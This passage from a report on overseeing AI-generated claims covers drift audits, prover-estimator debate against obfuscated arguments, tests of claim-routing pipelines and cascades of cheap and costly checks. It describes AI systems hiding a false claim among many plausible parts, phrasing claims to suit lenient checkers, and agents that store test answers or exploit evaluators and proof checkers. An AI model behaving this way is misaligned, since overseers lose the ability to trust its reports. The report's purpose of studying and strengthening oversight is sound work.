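The paper's headline drift rates count unverifiable links as drift, so they measure record-keeping better than accuracy. For XCIENTIST, the rates range from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the task and the kind of link. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the unverified links, it found support for most of them, but it also found 34 more mismatches, previously hidden by missing records, in the other systems' work.

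The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each system made its own claims and XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit. People reviewed 20 of the links and changed six labels, all to "supported", sometimes because they found records the automated audit didn't have. The audit also doesn't show which part of XCIENTIST made the difference. Still, an operator could easily copy the basic idea by storing the version of the controller, the model and the sensor calibration with every claim, and reopening the claim when any of them changes.

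Drift tracking can't detect a mistake that was there from the start. The claim, the code and the logs could all match even if the thermal model never fitted the hall.

### When no single step looks wrong

Writing out every premise lets a dishonest or careless AI system split a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the bad one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It concerns debates in which one AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims and another picks one to challenge. These debates are a more elaborate version of the ones people judged in the experiments described earlier.

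*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. Suppose *x* is the product of two huge primes, and an AI system falsely claims that *x* is prime. The system divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. A fast test shows that *x* isn't prime, so both the system and its challenger know that at least one of these claims is false. But finding the false one would mean finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. When the challenger picks an interval, the system divides it into smaller intervals, and the challenger is no closer to finding the error.

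The operator could face a similar problem if the AI system divided all possible combinations of weather and load into 1,000 ranges and claimed that the hall stays cool in each. If the hall gets too hot in one range and the operator tests 20 at random, the operator has only a 2% chance of finding it.

#### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, in which the challenger doesn't have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the last round, the protocol compares the probability with human judgement. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction of the error right, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

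Suppose a false claim has *q* parts, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 1/*q* probability of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 1/*q*. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1/*q*², so the prover gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw.

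The main theorem has a part for dishonest provers and a part for honest ones. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low unless its original answers are usually right. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and the result holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated. An honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward against any estimator, but only under two assumptions:

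- **Provability:** The prover can correctly answer every smaller question that its argument might lead to.
- **Stability:** Small errors in the probabilities of the parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

An argument that rests on a majority of many studies can be quite stable. If two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs all *q* of its parts to hold, ρ is *q*, because in the worst case the chances of failure add up, as they did in the operator's calculation.

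If an honest argument isn't stable, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

#### How much the theorem helps an overseer

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It implies that, with the right training, the prover will answer correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where *d* is the depth of the argument. For a safety argument that splits into three necessary parts at each of four levels, ρ is 3 and *d* is 4. Guaranteeing correct answers 95% of the time would then require each assumption to hold on all but about one question in 24,000.

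The estimator's computation also grows with 2³ᑫ, so each step can have only a few parts. Going from three parts to ten multiplies this factor by about two million. The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than *q*, which isn't the case when every part of the argument is necessary.

The guarantee is also about average rewards over many questions, so it describes what training should produce and doesn't give the operator a verdict on one argument about one controller. And the protocol takes the final human judgement as correct, so a debate won't correct human judges who wrongly believe that the thermal model fits the hall.

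The stability condition suggests a better safety argument. If the controller's safety depends on the model, the sensor and the software all being right, one hidden mistake is enough to make it unsafe. An independent thermometer that cuts power to the servers at 26.5 °C would protect them even if the new controller failed. The safety argument would then be much shorter, because the operator would only need to check that the thermometer and the switch work.

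## Testing whether the routing works

The operator of the data hall now has a check for each type of claim, but doesn't know how often the pipeline as a whole passes a false one. To find out, someone has to test it on claims already known to be true or false. The operator can then compare the results with those of a single general judge.

### Counting three verdicts on each route

The pipeline should return one of three verdicts on each claim: supported, contradicted or unresolved. Suppose the operator tests the route for records with 100 false claims and 100 true ones:

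| | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| True claims | 80 | 4 | 16 |

False acceptance is 10%, false rejection is 4%, and coverage is 84.5%. Counting "unresolved" as "contradicted" would raise the apparent false rejection rate to 20%, and counting it as "supported" would raise the apparent false acceptance rate to 25%.

The operator needs a separate table for each route, along with the route's cost per claim and the time it takes. An average over all routes would be of little use, because a script can check a log entry in a second while a forecast may take a month to resolve.

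A single accuracy figure can also hide the error that matters most. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a cheap checker with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 human-labelled claims. The cheap checker scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8% on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight. But the cheap checker accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14%.

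### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant errors of every type:

| Type | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Proof | A valid Lean proof of a weaker statement than the one in the report |
| Future outcome | Forecasts at 0.95 from a source that is right 60% of the time |
| Record | A saving copied from the wrong run |
| Measurement | A reading from a sensor that someone has set 3 °C too low |
| Judgement | A safety argument with a necessary premise missing |
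| Mixed | Two true sentences about different trials, written as if about one |

The test also needs true claims, including some surprising ones, to measure false rejection. Reviewers shouldn't know which claims are planted, and someone must remove the false ones before anyone acts on the report.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a route's false acceptance rate. If a route accepts none of 30 planted errors, its real rate could still be nearly 10%. If it accepts 10 of 100, the rate is probably between 6% and 17%.

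Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI system's own. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had models of different sizes solve school mathematics problems, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini check the solutions without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong solutions, but 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. These models are old, but the pattern suggests that a checker's error rate can rise when the system it checks improves.

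The operator can borrow the design of that experiment. The AI system works on tasks whose answers the operator knows and the checkers don't, such as analysing last year's trials. The operator collects the errors the system makes naturally. Each new version of the system needs a new test.

### Auditing accepted claims

Once the pipeline is in use, the operator should also recheck a random sample of accepted claims with a better method. If 12 of 300 sampled claims turn out to be false, about 4% of all accepted claims are false.

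The share of supported claims that are false differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of false claims that the pipeline marks as supported. The operator can estimate the false acceptance rate only by also sampling the claims that the pipeline contradicts or leaves unresolved. Suppose the pipeline supports 800 claims, of which 32 are false, contradicts 100, of which 90 are false, and leaves 100 unresolved, of which 38 are false. Only 4% of the supported claims are false, but the pipeline has accepted 32 of the 160 false claims, or 20%.

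The auditor must not rely on the checker under test. In another experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the error rate implied by the checker stayed near 3% over several rounds of retraining, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance variation between runs.

### Separating sorting errors from checking errors

A false claim can get through because the right checker missed it or because the sorter sent it to the wrong checker. To tell these errors apart, the operator can run the same test claims twice, first with types assigned by people and then with types assigned by the sorter. The first run measures only checking errors, and the difference between the runs measures the effect of sorting errors.

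Few projects measure how accurately claims are sorted. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, measures how well a model identifies claims that need outside evidence. A small OpenAI model scored 79 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed claims and false alarms. *DEER* describes this as reliable, but the model made roughly one mistake for every two claims it correctly identified.

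The effect on the pipeline is simple to calculate. If the right route accepts a share *a* of false claims, the wrong route accepts a share *w*, and the sorter misroutes a share *m* of the false claims, then

false acceptance = (1 − *m*)*a* + *mw*

With *a* = 10%, *w* = 60% and *m* = 5%, false acceptance rises from 10% to 9.5% + 3% = 12.5%.

This assumes that the sorter misroutes true and false claims equally often. It may well misroute false ones more, because a claim that goes beyond its evidence is often vague about what the evidence is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the sorter misroutes 50 claims in total:

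| False claims among the 50 misrouted | Share of false claims misrouted | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 35% |

The sorter is 95% accurate in every row, so an overseer who knows only its overall accuracy can't tell these cases apart. The operator has to measure how accurately it sorts false claims.

### Running a cheap check first

Many pipelines save money by running a cheap check on every claim and a costly one only when needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that if the cheap check's scores are calibrated, the best policy needs only two thresholds. It accepts claims above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the costly check.

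Suppose the costly check costs $50, accepting a false claim costs $1,000, and rejecting a true one costs $250. If the cheap check gives a claim probability *p* of being true, accepting it costs $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, and rejecting it costs $250 × *p*. Accepting is therefore cheaper than the costly check when *p* is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheaper when *p* is below 0.2. If accepting a false temperature limit would cost $400,000, the threshold for accepting rises to 0.9999, so nearly every such claim should get the costly check.

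Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of this policy that adjusts its thresholds as it runs. An AI model solved 44.2% of Sudoku puzzles when the resource-intensive check examined every step, and 43.1% when the policy used that check selectively, with 46% fewer of those checks. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive, the policy used 29% fewer resource-intensive checks, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

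The method treats the more intensive check as always right, and it controls error rates only on average. The error rate could be much higher for one type of claim than for the others, so each route should have its own thresholds. The method also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the more intensive check, because otherwise nobody would notice if the lighter check began to accept errors.

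#### Savings that let more errors through

Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells AI chatbots, combined their two checkers in this way, sending about a third of the claims to GPT-6 Astra. The cost fell from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no clear change in accuracy. But the combination accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

Sending a similar share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random gave about the same accuracy. The saving therefore came from using GPT-6 Astra less often, and the cheap checker's confidence did little or nothing to improve the choice of claims. Do Rosario and Atef also show that choosing the threshold on the same claims used for scoring would have inflated the reported accuracy from 74.1% to 75.8%.

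A better second check can't fix errors that never reach it. Suppose the first check accepts 8% of false claims and sends another 30% to the second check, which accepts one in twenty of those. Together, the two checks accept 9.5% of false claims. A perfect second check would reduce that only to 8%.

Adding more checkers of the same kind has a similar limit, which *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses mathematically. Like sensors that share a cause of failure, these checkers can all be fooled by the same false claims, however many are used.

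#### Using the cheap check only to wait

*CoVeR* (Roh and Han, 2026) avoids part of this problem by never letting the low-compute check accept anything. It manages an AI agent that searches for documents to answer questions requiring several facts. Normally, a language model checks after every search whether the agent has enough evidence. CoVeR first measures how similar the retrieved sentences are to each fact the answer needs. If any fact has no similar sentence among them, the agent keeps searching without consulting the language model.

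This removed 62–68% of the language model's checks on two sets of questions, and the share of correct answers changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a third set it removed 93%, but the checker hardly ever rated the evidence sufficient there, so skipping the checker made little difference. The similarity score could not replace the checker, because when Roh and Han required it to be as safe as the checker, it never rated the evidence sufficient.

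CoVeR needs a reasonable list of the facts to look for. Roh and Han tested it only on question answering, where the agent was right at most 31% of the time. It also didn't catch the main checker's mistakes, since a misleading passage that resembles the right one can fool both. Still, the principle suits the data hall, where a script can keep a claim from reaching the engineer while its cited log is missing, without ever approving claims.

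The timing of a resource-intensive check can matter more than its frequency. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), AI coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when a checker examined only the final phase of their work (4% of all steps) and 75.0% when it examined every fifth step.

### When verdicts become training rewards

So far the pipeline has only measured the AI system. If developers also reward the system for supported claims, it learns to produce whatever the checks accept, including false claims.

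Suppose the system gains one point for a supported claim and loses one for a contradicted claim, and every claim gets one of those verdicts. With the acceptance rates from the sorting example, a false claim on the right route scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so the system scores higher by leaving it out. On the wrong route, the same claim scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points to make that average negative.

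The system can therefore earn more reward by phrasing a claim to suit the most lenient checker. Checking "the hall is at 24 °C" takes a thermometer, but checking "the log records 24 °C" takes only the log. The second claim may be true even when the hall is overheating, and a hurried operator could easily mistake it for the first. Training on such rewards could push the pipeline towards the bottom row of the sorting table.

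Training can also make a test out of date even if the system doesn't learn clever phrasing. Suppose the system makes 100 false claims, and the checks catch 90. If training eliminates exactly the kinds of error the checks catch, only the other ten remain. The checks now accept 100% of the system's own false claims, while a test with the old planted errors would still show a 10% acceptance rate. Rajput and colleagues derive a similar floor mathematically but never reached it in practice, because retraining on corrections made their small models worse. Their experiment is evidence that a checker can miss a decline in a model's performance, but it doesn't show a model learning to deceive a checker.

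Clearer examples of systems exploiting checks include the rule-breaking code in the audit by Meng and colleagues and the shortcut in a definition that got agents' work past Lean. In the audit, code breaks the rules if it stores the answers to known test cases or exploits the way the evaluator assigns scores. The audited systems were searching for high scores rather than training on them, so the audit doesn't predict how often a trained system would break the rules. But both examples show that optimising against a check can find its gaps.

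Several defences follow from this:

- **Held-out checks:** Developers keep some checks out of training and compare their verdicts with those of the training checks. A growing gap suggests that the system is exploiting the training checks. This stops working if developers repeatedly choose between models by their held-out results.
- **Independent sorting:** The claimant shouldn't control the sorter, and the sorter's verdicts shouldn't feed into the reward.
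- **Required claims:** The operator lists the questions that every report must answer. Otherwise the system could raise its score by leaving out the crashed simulations and adding trivial facts about the manual.
- **Filtering before selection:** ScientistOne discards solutions that a model flags for rule-breaking before it picks the highest score. Even so, one exploit ended up in a finished paper.

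### Comparing routing with a single judge

No one appears to have compared type-based routing with a single general judge on the same set of proofs, forecasts, records, measurements and judgements. The closest experiment is *FactReview*, which labels each claim in a scientific paper with the kinds of evidence it needs. Separate agents then check the literature, derivations, code and experimental design, and the system runs the paper's code where it can.

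The researchers compared it with a single model call and with two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 300 papers. The agents received the same instructions and maximum budget. All the systems except Claude Code used GPT-5.5.

| System | Problem claims accepted | Sound claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
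| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| FactReview, accepting claims on less evidence | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| FactReview, with a model applying the final rules | 12.4% | 80.9% |

("Problem claims" are those that annotators marked as flawed or questionable.)

FactReview's less demanding version beat Codex on both measures, so its advantage doesn't come only from caution. But much of that advantage may not come from routing. The last row uses the same claims and evidence as FactReview's main result and differs only in that a language model, instead of a program, turns the evidence into a verdict. That change accounts for 5.6 of the 8.5 percentage points between FactReview and Codex.

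Another test comes closer to isolating the benefit of matching checks to claims. On 60 papers, FactReview accepted 7.2% of problem claims when it chose its questions to suit each paper's claims, and 9.1% when it asked the same questions about every paper. This suggests a modest benefit. However, the annotators started from claims that FactReview had extracted, which may have favoured it, and nobody measured how often FactReview mislabelled a claim. Model calls cost $3.20 per paper, and the total cost was $14.40 per paper when FactReview completed an experiment.

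Other comparisons involve choosing among AI judges or verifiers, with mixed results. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) used a small labelled sample to learn which judges to consult on which kinds of example. On a test with several kinds of deliberately misleading answer, this method was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for a panel of all seven. On two other tests, the results gave no reason to consult more than one judge. The method also requires knowing the kind of example before choosing a judge, and identifying the kind is the step that can go wrong in sorting claims.

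Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteAudit*, found no benefit from routing on school mathematics problems. They trained 480 routers to choose among verifiers for each problem, and at the main price setting none beat the best fixed choice. In three of four set-ups, one verifier did as well as the full set. Comparing the routers only with the full set would have credited them with a saving that could be had by dropping the redundant verifiers. However, the test had only a 44% chance of detecting a gain of three percentage points, and all the problems were of one type.

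*VerifyBench* (2025) points to a trade-off that could explain some of this variation. Specialised verifiers were more accurate, while general models missed fewer correct answers and handled unusual wording better.

#### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would use real reports from a current AI system, with equal numbers of true and false claims of each type, plus mixed claims. The false ones should include both planted errors and errors the system made naturally. People would establish the truth by methods that none of the checkers can see, and the forecasts would concern finished trials whose results are still secret. Every claim would go through five arrangements:

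| Arrangement | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One general judge reads the whole report | The simplest alternative |
| The same judge takes one claim at a time | The benefit of splitting |
| A sorter sends each claim to a specialised checker | Routing as an overseer would use it |
| People assign the types, and the same checkers follow | The cost of sorting errors |
| The best fixed set of checkers examines every claim | Whether choosing by type adds anything |

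The general judge needs the same budget as the specialised checkers, and the same logs, thermometer readings and access to Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* roughly matched budgets by giving a plain judge about as many separate calls as its own method used, and the extra calls alone didn't explain that method's advantage. The same program should turn the judge's and the checkers' evidence into verdicts, since FactReview's results suggest that this step can matter more than routing.

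The test would mainly compare how often routing and the general judge accept false claims when coverage and false rejection rates are equal. It would also compare cost and delay. Suppose that, of all the false claims, the judge accepts 8% that routing stops, and routing accepts 3% that the judge stops. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 340 false claims. Testing each of the five claim types and mixed claims separately would take about 2,000 false claims and as many true ones.

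If checking claims one at a time worked as well as routing them, an overseer could skip the sorter. If routing worked well only when people assigned the claim types, the sorter would need improvement. The researchers should then repeat the test after training the AI system against each arrangement, because the arrangement that catches the most honest mistakes may not be the hardest to exploit.
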